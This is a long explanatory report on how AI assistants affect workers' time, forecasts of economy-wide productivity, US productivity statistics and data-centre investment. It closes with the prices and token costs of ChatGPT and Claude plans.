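An average saving of 3% comes to 72 minutes in a 40-hour week. Humlum and Vestergaard asked Danish chatbot users how they used the time they saved. About 85% said they spent it on other work tasks, and about 30% said they spent some of it on the tasks they had sped up, perhaps to do them better or to check the results. Fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. People could evidently give more than one answer. Some may have been reluctant to admit to resting, and part of the saving in the Copilot trial came outside working hours, so leisure probably gets more of the saved time than users reported.

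Part of the "other work" exists only because of AI. Among users whose employers had not promoted chatbots, 8% had taken on new tasks because of them. The share was about twice as high among users whose employers had promoted them. Roughly 42% of the new tasks involved producing content, such as drafts and ideas. Another 35% involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about a quarter involved fitting chatbots into the workplace.

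Some of this work falls on people who get no benefit. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten said chatbots had given them extra work, mostly monitoring and responding to pupils' use of AI. A calculation based only on the hours users save would leave out this extra work.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares occupations across European countries and finds no detectable effect of early AI adoption on the make-up of jobs. This is compatible with the Danish study, in which individuals were asked directly and most reported no new tasks. A change that affects fewer than one in five users can easily go undetected in an average for a whole occupation.

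The monetary value of the saved time therefore depends mostly on the other tasks workers do with it, and pay records do not measure what those tasks are worth. If they are as valuable as the rest of a person's work, a 3% time saving raises output by about 3%, and employers or their customers have so far kept most of that gain. If they are worth half as much, output rises by about 1.5%.

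## Models that turn task speedups into economy-wide growth

To estimate what faster tasks will do for a whole economy, economists usually start by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI speeds up by the average saving on that work. The method is simple, but its forecasts have ranged from a gain of about 0.5% over ten years to one of about 20%.

### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication comes from a result the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose that writing reports takes up $5 of every $100 a country spends on production, and AI makes reports 20% cheaper. The same reports now need only $4 worth of labour and equipment, which frees $1 worth for other work. In a competitive economy, a dollar's worth of labour or equipment produces about a dollar's worth of output wherever it is used. Total output therefore rises by about 1%, the 5% share times the 20% saving.

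With many tasks, the gains add up:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ sum over all tasks of (share of economic activity × cost saving)

For whole industries, the right weight is the industry's sales divided by national output, because cheaper steel, for example, also makes cars cheaper.

The result is exact only for very small changes. A large saving changes how much people spend on a task, so multiplying by the old share gives the wrong answer. The theorem also fails if the freed workers rest or lose their jobs instead of doing other useful work, or if prices don't reflect what the work is worth. For example, an advertisement that only takes customers from a rival has a price but adds little to total output. The theorem also can't count products that don't exist yet, because they have no share to multiply by.

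### The same formula with different inputs

Daron Acemoglu of MIT applied the theorem to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 working paper published in a journal in 2025. He started with an estimate that AI could significantly speed up tasks worth 19.9% of US output. He assumed that using AI would be profitable for only 23% of these, or 4.6% of the economy. AI would cut labour costs for those tasks by 27%. Since labour makes up 57% of their cost, total costs would fall by about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a gain of about 0.7% over ten years, and the published paper puts it at no more than 0.66%.

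Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early trials tested tasks that are relatively easy for AI. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) gives Acemoglu's more cautious estimate as 0.53%.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used different inputs in the same formula and got 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The last column of the table shows Acemoglu's result with just one of his inputs replaced by theirs.

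| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Part of that share where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four multiplied | 0.7% | 6.8% | |

None of the changes looks extreme alone, but together they multiply the result almost tenfold. Aghion and Bunel got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by setting every input to the lowest and then the highest value they considered plausible.

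Exposure makes the most difference, and Aghion and Bunel's figure for it is the weakest of their inputs. The 19.9% comes from researchers who examined jobs task by task. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study that compared AI with the abilities each job requires. Nursing, for example, requires reading and reasoning, which AI can do, but nurses spend much of their day on physical care. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the study does not measure a share of national output, and they assume that the share would be similar.

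Acemoglu's weakest input is the 23%, which comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. At the prices of the time, American firms would have saved money by using the software in 23% of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu kept that share fixed for ten years. Aghion and Bunel point out that computing has been getting about 22% cheaper a year, which would raise the share to around 50% in a decade.

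Both papers take their saving per task from the early trials. Acemoglu averaged the 40% from Noy and Zhang's writing experiment with the 14% from an early version of the customer-support study. Aghion and Bunel used 25% for customer support because the agents' gains grew over the first few months. They also included the 56% from Peng and colleagues' coding exercise, which Acemoglu left out as too narrow.

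### What agents and falling prices have changed

The 23% estimate comes from a study of image recognition and is now badly out of date for AI assistants. A worker who earns $40 an hour recovers the price of a $20 monthly subscription by saving half an hour a month, so cost rules out few of the tasks that a chatbot does well. Agents use more computing power and people still have to check their work, but the image-recognition study is a poor guide to those costs too.

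The 19.9% is also probably too low. It dates from 2023, before coding agents were in wide use.

Bick and his co-authors surveyed American workers in August 2026, and the answers allow a rough check. They imply that AI already affects about 7% of work, more than the 4.6% Acemoglu assumed for a whole decade but far less than the 30% implied by Aghion and Bunel's inputs. They also imply an average saving of 28%, almost exactly Acemoglu's figure. With labour at 57% of costs, the formula gives a gain of about 1.2%. Workers may be overestimating, but even if they save only half as much time as they report, the gain is close to Acemoglu's ten-year forecast.

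### Revised estimates

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) gives the most optimistic of the newer estimates. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, either unaided or with one of 13 language models. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute at a fixed basic rate per task, and each year of progress in the models cut task time by about 8%. Merali extended this trend five years ahead, when people with AI would be 175% more productive than people without it. He kept Acemoglu's figures for exposure (19.9%) and labour's share (57%), and assumed that AI would be profitable to use in every exposed task. Multiplying the three percentages gives an economy-wide gain of 20% over the decade.

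However, the formula uses a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who becomes 2.75 times as productive needs 64% less time per task, and using 64% instead of the 175% productivity gain gives a result of 7.2%. Even if AI did all of the exposed work at no cost, the overall saving would be only 11.3%. A result of 20% would require workers to spend as long on these tasks as before and produce 2.75 times as much, with each additional piece of work worth as much as the first. That is unlikely, because people often use AI for extra work that was not worth doing by hand.

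The 81% figure is also uncertain. A few very quick finishers can greatly raise average earnings per minute, and the average time per task fell by only about two minutes out of 27, which may be due to chance.

In November 2025, Anthropic instead based its projection on 100,000 user conversations, using Claude to estimate how long each task would have taken with and without AI. By these estimates, AI cut task time by about 80%. Anthropic calculated that if everyone in the United States adopted the models of the time over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year and total factor productivity by an extra 1.1%. The labour productivity figure is higher because Anthropic assumed that firms would invest more as efficiency rose, which would further raise output per hour.

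Anthropic applied the time savings it estimated to every instance of the same task in the economy, although people mostly bring Claude the tasks it is good at. It also did not count the time people spend checking and correcting the answers. It measured each gain by the natural logarithm of the speedup, so an 80% cut in time counts as a gain of 161%. This is reasonable if people keep spending the same share of their money on a task as it gets cheaper. If they want no more of it than before, the 1.8% estimate falls by roughly half.

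Anthropic (2026) updated the estimate in January using conversations from November 2025. This time it accounted for Claude's failures, which cut the forecast roughly in half. The Decoder reports that when companies sent Claude tasks through their own software, it succeeded at about 60% of those of under an hour and about 45% of those of over five hours. Success fell much more slowly with task length in ordinary chats, where users can correct Claude as they go.

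That brings it close to other published forecasts, which mostly ranged from 0.1 to about 1 percentage point of extra labour productivity growth a year (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025).

### Bottlenecks across the economy

Suppose AI makes half of all work ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. If people want the products of both halves in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law applies to the whole economy, so output rises by 82% and could never double, however fast AI made its half. But if people always split their spending equally between the two, output more than triples, because they buy much more of the products that have become cheaper.

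Economists measure this willingness to switch with the elasticity of substitution. When it is below one, spending moves towards things AI has not made cheaper, which increasingly determine how fast the economy can grow. A family whose tax advice and software become almost free may spend the savings on childcare or a bigger house. The elasticity has little effect on a forecast of 1%, but it matters greatly for one of 100%.

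People can be a bottleneck even in tasks that AI does well. In Merali's experiment, the best models working alone scored above 6 out of 7 on analytical tasks. People who used those models scored about 4.3, no better than people with much weaker ones, apparently because they made good answers worse. An employer could avoid this by using the model's answer unedited, but would have to be confident that the answer was right.

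Today's bottlenecks may not be permanent. Jones and Tonetti, who studied earlier automation, point out that a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the savings come only later, as the machine improves. If AI takes over a task for $25 that a person did for $25, and its cost then falls by 20% a year, the saving is about two-thirds after five years. A forecast that assumes AI will stay at its present abilities omits these later savings.

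### New products and faster research

The formula counts only cheaper ways of doing existing work. In a survey of nearly 750 American finance executives, Baslandze and colleagues found that AI's effect on productivity came mainly from developing new products and reaching customers more effectively, not from cutting costs. Imas, who summarises the survey, also describes a study of book publishing by Reimers and Waldfogel, which found that new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025. Their average quality fell, but the thousand best new books in each category each month were better than before. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that the wider choice could eventually increase readers' consumer surplus by 25% to 50%.

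New products can also add less than they appear to. Readers have no more time to read than they did in 2022, and the top hundred books in each category had not improved.

AI's largest effect on growth could come through research. A permanent rise in the rate at which researchers find useful ideas would raise growth permanently, whereas cheaper production raises it only until everyone has adopted the technology. Aghion and Bunel therefore regard their estimate of 0.68 points as something of a lower bound, though they also warn that a few dominant technology companies could keep out competitors and hold growth down.

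Research has its own bottlenecks. AI can suggest millions of new materials, but someone still has to make and test them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises several models of this problem, and in most of them the parts of the economy that are hard to improve keep growth within bounds even after AI automates much of research. But it also describes a 2026 model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation reaches new tasks quickly enough. Evidence from the best-placed laboratories is conflicting so far, as Google DeepMind's two accounts of its own progress show.

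### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson offer a reason why official productivity figures may understate a new technology's benefits at first. Firms have to retrain staff, reorganise departments and rebuild procedures before they can use the technology well. Statisticians count the wages firms pay for this work as a cost, but mostly do not count the resulting improvements in organisation as an asset.

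Suppose a company's 100 employees produce $10 million of output a year. It assigns five of them to redesign its procedures around AI. Output falls to $9.5 million, so measured productivity drops by 5%. A year later the five return to their old jobs, and the new procedures raise output to $10.6 million. Measured productivity jumps by almost 12%, about twice the true 6% improvement over the starting level. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like the letter J.

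The uncounted investment can be very large. Imas reports that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting the investment that accompanied computer hardware and software would put total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI assistants.

Jason Furman, a former chairman of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, sees firms at different stages of adopting AI. Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, quotes him as saying that some firms have hired many people to work out how to use AI but have seen no results yet. He says most firms have not used it on a large scale, while perhaps a tenth have worked out how to use it and become much more productive. He expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year.

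The J-curve is hard to test because both weak and strong productivity figures are consistent with it. Even if AI were useless, the statistics would look the same for some years, because firms would still spend heavily on reorganising and get little for it. The theory gains support only if firms that invested early in reorganising later outperform similar firms that didn't.

Its supporters cite the history of earlier technologies. Factories first used electric motors to replace a steam engine or water wheel, and kept the central shaft that drove all the machines. The large gains came decades later, when each machine had its own small motor and owners could rearrange the factory floor. Aghion and Bunel calculate that electricity raised Europe's annual productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points in the 1920s, and that computers raised America's by 0.8 points from the mid-1990s. They use these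 figures as a second forecast for AI.

They also suggest that a thirty-year delay would place AI's gains in the next few years, but only if the delay is counted from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s. Counting from ChatGPT's release would postpone the gains until the 2050s. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey doubts that time alone will bring them. According to Hazan, he argues that regulatory obstacles, poor incentives in science and a decline in new firms limited the computer boom to barely a decade and largely to the United States. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) expects AI to do no better than that boom, and probably worse.

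### How fast organisations can change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does, and that this will determine how quickly its effects arrive. Even if AI discovers promising drugs much faster, patients will still wait years for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues see this as a reason to ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by doing more testing on computers, and not as proof that AI can't help.

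They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. A forecast that applies the savings from easily checked tasks to all work will therefore be too high.

The opposing argument is that agents need less reorganisation than electric motors did, because they can use the software and documents a company already has. New firms can also build their procedures around AI from the start and take business from slower rivals. This seems plausible in software, where a new firm needs little equipment and few permits, but much less so in hospitals or construction.

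Better AI can make it worthwhile for firms to reorganise work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models jobs as a series of steps, some of which AI can do. If AI can reliably do only the first and third steps of a job, a person has to take over and check the work twice. If AI can also do the second, it can do all three in a row and the person checks only once. A modest improvement in AI can therefore produce a sudden jump in productivity, but only if the firm rearranges who does what. Data on real jobs fit this model. Workers use AI for a smaller share of steps when the steps it could do are scattered.

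The largest forecasts depend on AI very quickly taking over much more work. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute, describe three possible paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by then. In the substantial one, national output is 8% higher by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. These scenarios illustrate what would follow from a given pace of automation, but the model cannot show which pace is likely.

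In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest that 4% to 5% is a more reasonable expectation. They accept that AI's abilities are already exploding, but expect long and unpredictable delays before this affects national output. Growth of 4% to 5% would still be far higher than Acemoglu's or Aghion and Bunel's inputs can produce.

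## What national productivity statistics show

US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Output per hour rose by about 1.2% in those three months, which would amount to 4.9% if it continued for a year. Over the year to the third quarter, it rose by 2.4%.

Productivity has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. That is much faster than the 1.5% a year of the previous business cycle, from late 2007 to late 2019, but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947.

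Output per hour is now a little over 5% higher than if the 1.5% pace had continued after 2019, but less than 1% higher than if it had grown at the long-run average, so how much there is to explain depends on the comparison. American workers' estimates of the time AI saves them imply that it had raised productivity by about 1.7% by August 2026, roughly a third of the larger gap, though that figure is probably too high.

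### How much one quarter can prove

The BLS first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and by 2.1% over the year (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). It raised both figures in December. Almost all of the change came from a higher estimate of output, while the estimate of hours worked hardly moved. Mutikani reports that government statisticians had raised their estimate of growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, from 3.4% to 4.3%.

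Revisions of this size are common and go in both directions. The table shows four recent quarters, using figures from the BLS, CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*, Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* and Quartz (2026).

| Quarter | Earlier estimate (annual rate) | Later estimate (annual rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
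| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

Even the later estimates aren't final. The BLS has since called 4.9% the highest rate in six years, so it must have lowered its 5.2% estimate for 2025. In March 2026 it also cut its estimates of hours worked for six past quarters. Those cuts and the growth recorded for the fourth quarter of 2025 raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

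One strong quarter also has a large effect on the yearly figure. If productivity had grown at 2.1% in the third quarter of 2026, as it did in the second, growth over the year would have been about 1.7%, below the long-run average rather than above it. Someone reading the data in June, after the 0.3% quarter, could have argued just as well that the productivity boom was over.

### The argument over AI's share

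Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who co-wrote the study of American customer-support agents, made the best-known case that AI is raising productivity in the *Financial Times* in February 2026. Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026) quotes the main points. The government had just revised 2025 job growth down by about 403,000, while GDP remained strong, growing 3.7% in the fourth quarter. Strong output with fewer workers than previously reported means higher productivity. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its earlier average of 1.4%.

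Official figures have been weaker. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, the government's estimate of GDP growth in that quarter, released later in February, was only 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. The BLS now puts productivity growth at 2.1% for 2025, after 3.0% in 2024, so productivity growth slowed while AI use was spreading quickly. The revision of 403,000 jobs is only about a quarter of one percent of American employment, so it could not have raised output per worker by much more than that.

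Brynjolfsson also has a business interest because he co-founded an AI consulting firm, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. But he has backed his view with a bet. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* reports that he bet the economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth would average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. After nearly seven years at 2.3%, he would win if growth averaged about 0.8% a year for the rest of the decade, whether or not AI caused it.

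Jason Furman, the former White House economist, now partly agrees with Brynjolfsson. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) believes that AI is beginning to raise productivity, but describes the signs as "debatable and not large". In July he told Feng that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, and was not necessarily the main cause of faster growth. That would be about a tenth of the gap between actual productivity and the old 1.5% trend.

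Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that AI has raised productivity in some fields but does not explain the growth in the national figures. He calculates that labour productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, and that the weak start to 2026 turned total factor productivity growth negative. He spoke before the strong third quarter, but his point about total factor productivity doesn't depend on one quarter.

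Researchers at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, mostly hold views closer to Furman's than to Brynjolfsson's. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, though they expect large effects eventually. They attribute the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

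### Which industries became more productive

If AI were behind the pickup, productivity should have risen most in the industries that use it most. Nida Çakır Melek and Sydney Miller of the Kansas City Fed compared industries' productivity growth between mid-2022 and mid-2025 with that in the 2010s. Productivity grew by about 2.5% a year in the later period and 1.2% in the earlier one.

They ranked industries from the smallest contribution to national productivity growth to the largest and added up the contributions in that order. The total stayed below zero until they had included industries making up 64% of the economy. The gains and losses in those industries roughly cancelled out, so the remaining 36% accounted for all of the net growth. Ranking industries from worst to best will always make growth look somewhat concentrated, but growth was less concentrated in the 2010s.

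Industries where the share of firms using AI was ten percentage points higher had productivity growth about two percentage points a year higher on average. But AI use explained only about a fifth of the differences in productivity growth between industries, and fast-growing industries may simply have been quicker to adopt it. When Çakır Melek and Miller compared how much each industry contributed to the national pickup, AI use explained less than 3% of the differences. Manufacturing's contribution, for example, rose by more than the information sector's, even though a smaller share of manufacturers use AI.

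Output per worker in the information sector rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.2% for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Its growth has averaged 7.7% since 2010, so the latest figure is about six points above that average.

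The information sector employs 1.8% of workers, but the St. Louis Fed's data imply that each of them produces about four times as much as the average worker. The sector would then account for around 7% of output, and its six extra percentage points of growth would add about 0.4 points to national growth. Some of that probably comes from selling AI rather than using it, because the sector includes many of the companies that supply AI and the data centres that run it.

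*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) sorts industries into broader groups with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in the highly exposed group, which includes finance and professional services, but the trends in all three groups had been fairly steady over time, so the difference is weak evidence of an AI effect. A gap that widened from now on would be stronger evidence.

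The national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so statisticians have to estimate its contribution. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a paper from the agency that calculates US GDP, estimates in its main model that AI raised productivity. The result was less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

### Slow hiring, a changing workforce and hidden output

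Productivity can rise without any new technology. Suppose a company had work for only 100 employees during the pandemic but kept 110 because it expected business to recover. Over the next few years ten people leave and it doesn't replace them. Output stays the same, so output per worker rises by 10%. The company can't repeat this gain once the surplus workers have left.

Philip Luck thinks most of the American pickup in productivity growth came from employers working off surplus labour they had kept during the pandemic. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, he shows that output has grown about as fast since 2022 as it did before the pandemic, while labour growth slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. Growth in hours slowed most in industries that had kept the most surplus workers in 2020 and 2021.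 None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries cut back on labour or became more productive.

Luck's detailed industry data end in 2024, before coding agents came into wide use, so they can't rule out a later effect. His explanation also becomes less convincing the longer the growth lasts. Companies should have shed most of their surplus workers by now, yet productivity rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while total hours grew slightly.

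Hiring is still very slow. Employers added only about 15,000 jobs a month in 2025, according to The Economist, and an average of 63,000 a month in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mutikani. AI might be one reason, but employment has often grown more slowly than output in the past. In nearly a third of the years since 1950, the difference was at least two percentage points.

Average productivity also changes when the mix of workers changes. In an economy with 50 restaurant workers who each produce $40 an hour and 50 office workers who each produce $80, the average is $60. If five restaurant workers move to offices and produce as much as their new colleagues, the average rises to $62, although neither industry has become more productive. If those five stop working instead, the average rises to about $61, while total output falls by about 3%.

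Both kinds of change have happened in the United States. Economists at the Canadian bank BMO note that many people left hotels, restaurants and some shops for more productive industries during and after the pandemic. The Economist argues that tighter immigration policy has removed workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. Neither source estimates the effect on national productivity.

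How hard people work also varies over the business cycle. A waiter serves more tables on a busy night, which raises output per hour even though the restaurant is run no better. The San Francisco Fed publishes a measure of total factor productivity that removes such changes. Luck reports that it grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. This is the best evidence so far against a broad gain in efficiency, although estimates of how intensively people and machines work are uncertain.

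Measurement problems could also hide a real gain. In many services, statisticians calculate output by dividing revenue by a price index. If a translation agency handles twice as many pages at half the price, its revenue stays the same, and its measured output doubles only if the index records the whole fall in price. Soto and colleagues list this among the reasons AI's effects are hard to measure. Another is the uncounted investment in new procedures behind the J-curve.

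The time savings that workers report would raise productivity by less than 2% even if the statistics captured them perfectly, so these problems don't justify assuming a large hidden gain.

### Building data centres and using AI

Building a data centre raises GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending and subtracting imports. If Microsoft pays an American contractor $100 million for a building, GDP rises by $100 million. If it then fills the building with $300 million worth of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $300 million and cancel out. The $400 million project therefore adds $100 million to GDP.

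Imports greatly reduce the current boom's effect on GDP. Furman puts spending on data centres and the equipment in them at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, this was 1.3% of GDP above the trend from 2015 to 2022. Assuming that companies import three-quarters of what they buy, he used the Fed's model of the economy and estimated that the boom has raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. These effects grow to 0.6% and 0.3 points when he includes the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend.

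The Economist cites an earlier, much more dramatic calculation by Furman, in which data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That figure is a share of recorded growth, not an estimate of how much the economy would have grown without the investment. The newer estimate accounts for imports and for the higher interest rates the Fed sets in response to extra demand.

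Construction also has little effect on productivity, because electricians and builders add to total hours as well as to output. In Furman's simulation of the building boom, GDP rises by 0.3% and employment by roughly 0.1%, so output per worker rises by about 0.2% over about two years. Furman left out any productivity gains from using the data centres.

Once a data centre is running, its sales can raise the productivity of the information sector without making its customers more productive. The hypothetical claims adjuster's employer pays $20 a month for her assistant. If she settles no more claims than before, the insurer's monthly contribution to GDP falls by $20, because it has a new cost and no extra output, while the AI industry's contribution rises by $20. Total GDP rises only if she produces more. Rapid growth among AI suppliers is therefore weak evidence of what AI does for the rest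 of the economy.

Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, makes the same distinction when he discusses inflation. He believes the construction boom is currently pushing up demand and prices (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). He expects any easing of inflation from higher productivity to come later, but gave no date.

### The Solow paradox

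In the 1980s Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and Lichtenberg and many others have applied the line to AI. Personal computers were common in offices by the late 1980s, yet productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year from 1987 to 1995, according to Luck's figures.

Output growth rose from about 3% a year to about 5% between 1995 and 2000, and productivity growth rose with it. Aghion and Bunel estimate that computers added 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth from the mid-1990s. According to The Economist, much of the improvement came from retailers, which used computers to reorganise deliveries and stock, rather than from the technology industry.

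The comparison with AI is only partly right. Solow was puzzled because computers were spreading while productivity growth was poor. Today productivity growth is reasonably good, but it is hard to connect to AI. Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, told Axios that the surge had come a little earlier this time, but that companies say they haven't seen the gains from AI yet. The labour market is also different, since total hours rose from 1987 to 1995 but have barely grown in the past year.

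In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster assume that the economy switches between long periods of fast and slow productivity growth, and estimate how likely it is to be in a fast one. Using data up to the end of 2025, they put the probability at 57% based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on total factor productivity. Labour productivity pulled ahead of total factor productivity in a similar way from about mid-1996, when companies were investing heavily in computers.

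Abdelrahman and Foerster then repeated the calculation using only data up to 1997. Both probabilities were rising, but neither clearly showed the boom that was already under way. Economists at the time were even less certain, because they had only the unrevised figures. A lasting rise in productivity growth can therefore take years to confirm.

That uncertainty matters for interest rates and government borrowing. If productivity growth has permanently risen, the economy can expand more quickly without inflation, and the Fed can keep interest rates lower. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, has made this argument, though Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reports that he now gives more attention to the risks. The Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts government finances, added an allowance for AI to its productivity forecast in February 2026.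 Luck calculates that if the gains since 2022 turn out to be a temporary result of slow hiring, the government could have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years.

The mid-1990s give some reason for optimism, but Abdelrahman and Foerster chose a period that is now known to have ended in a boom. Productivity also jumped after the 2008 financial crisis, when companies had cut jobs faster than output, but a decade of unusually slow growth followed.

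## What individuals and employers pay for AI assistants

Most people who use an AI assistant pay nothing for it. Individuals who do pay usually choose a flat monthly fee, while many businesses pay according to how much text the model processes and generates. The table shows US prices. The Claude prices come from *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, and the ChatGPT prices come from OpenAI's announcement of its Go plan.

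| Product | Price |
|---|---|
| Free versions of ChatGPT and Claude | Nothing, but ChatGPT shows advertisements |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 a month, with advertisements |
| ChatGPT Plus or Claude Pro | $20 a month |
| Claude Max, for heavy use | $100 or $200 a month |
| Claude Team, for businesses | $25 a month per person, or $125 with a larger allowance ($20 and $100 with yearly billing) |
| Claude Enterprise, for larger organisations | From $20 a month per person, plus a charge for all use |
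| Claude Opus 5.5 for software developers | $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written |

### Paying by the token

A token is the unit of text a language model processes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. In ordinary English, 1,000 tokens make about 750 words. Customers pay for the tokens the model writes and for those it reads, including any attached documents and the conversation so far. On each Claude model that Sacra lists, a token the model writes costs five times as much as one it reads.

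If the claims adjuster gives Opus 5.5 a claim file of 10,000 tokens and gets back a report of 1,000, reading the file costs 4 cents and writing the report costs 2, for a total of 6 cents. The same job would cost 3 cents with Sonnet 5.5 and 15 cents with Fable 5.1. At Opus 5.5's price, she would need about 330 reports a month before paying by the token cost more than a $20 monthly subscription.

Agents use far more tokens because they work in steps, such as opening a document or looking up a rule, and at each step the model rereads much of what has happened so far. If an agent takes 50 steps to investigate a claim, reading 30,000 tokens and writing 500 at each, it reads 1.5 million tokens and writes 25,000. That costs $6.50 on Opus 5.5, which is more than 100 times the cost of the single report and about a third of a month's subscription.

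Suppliers can reduce this cost by storing text the model has already read and charging less when the model reuses it. Anthropic charges $0.25 per million stored tokens for Fable 5.1 instead of the usual $10, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

The price per token can also mislead, because models divide text into tokens differently. *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a notice from Anthropic that its newer models turn the same text into about 30% more tokens. If the price per token stays the same, customers pay about 30% more for the same text.

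### How many users pay

In February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. By December it had about 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million paid.

Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, points out that the December total includes business plans and the earlier total of 50 million did not, so comparing the two overstates the growth. With business users in both totals, the number of payers rose by about 70%, from 59 million to 100 million. Their share of weekly users rose from 6.6% to 8.3%.

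Other counts of who pays give very different shares. About 3% of US households paid for AI in Bank of America's data, while a quarter of AI users in a Stanford survey had a paid subscription.

These shares have different denominators. OpenAI counts everyone in the world who uses ChatGPT in a given week, including many people in countries where $20 is a lot of money. The bank's 3% is a share of all households, including those that never use AI. If half of American households use AI, 3% of all households is 6% of those that use it, which is close to ChatGPT's share. The Stanford figure leaves out non-users, and its respondents could be paying for any assistant, not only ChatGPT.

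The different denominators explain only part of the gap. If half of households used AI and a quarter of those paid, about 12% of all households would pay, four times the share the bank found. The bank may miss some payments, such as subscriptions that an employer covers or that customers buy with another bank's card. People who answer surveys about AI are also probably keener on it than the average user, and some may have counted a plan from work. Among AI users in the general public, the share who pay seems likely to be well below a quarter.

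### From $12 billion to $50 billion

Fifty million subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in $12 billion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*.

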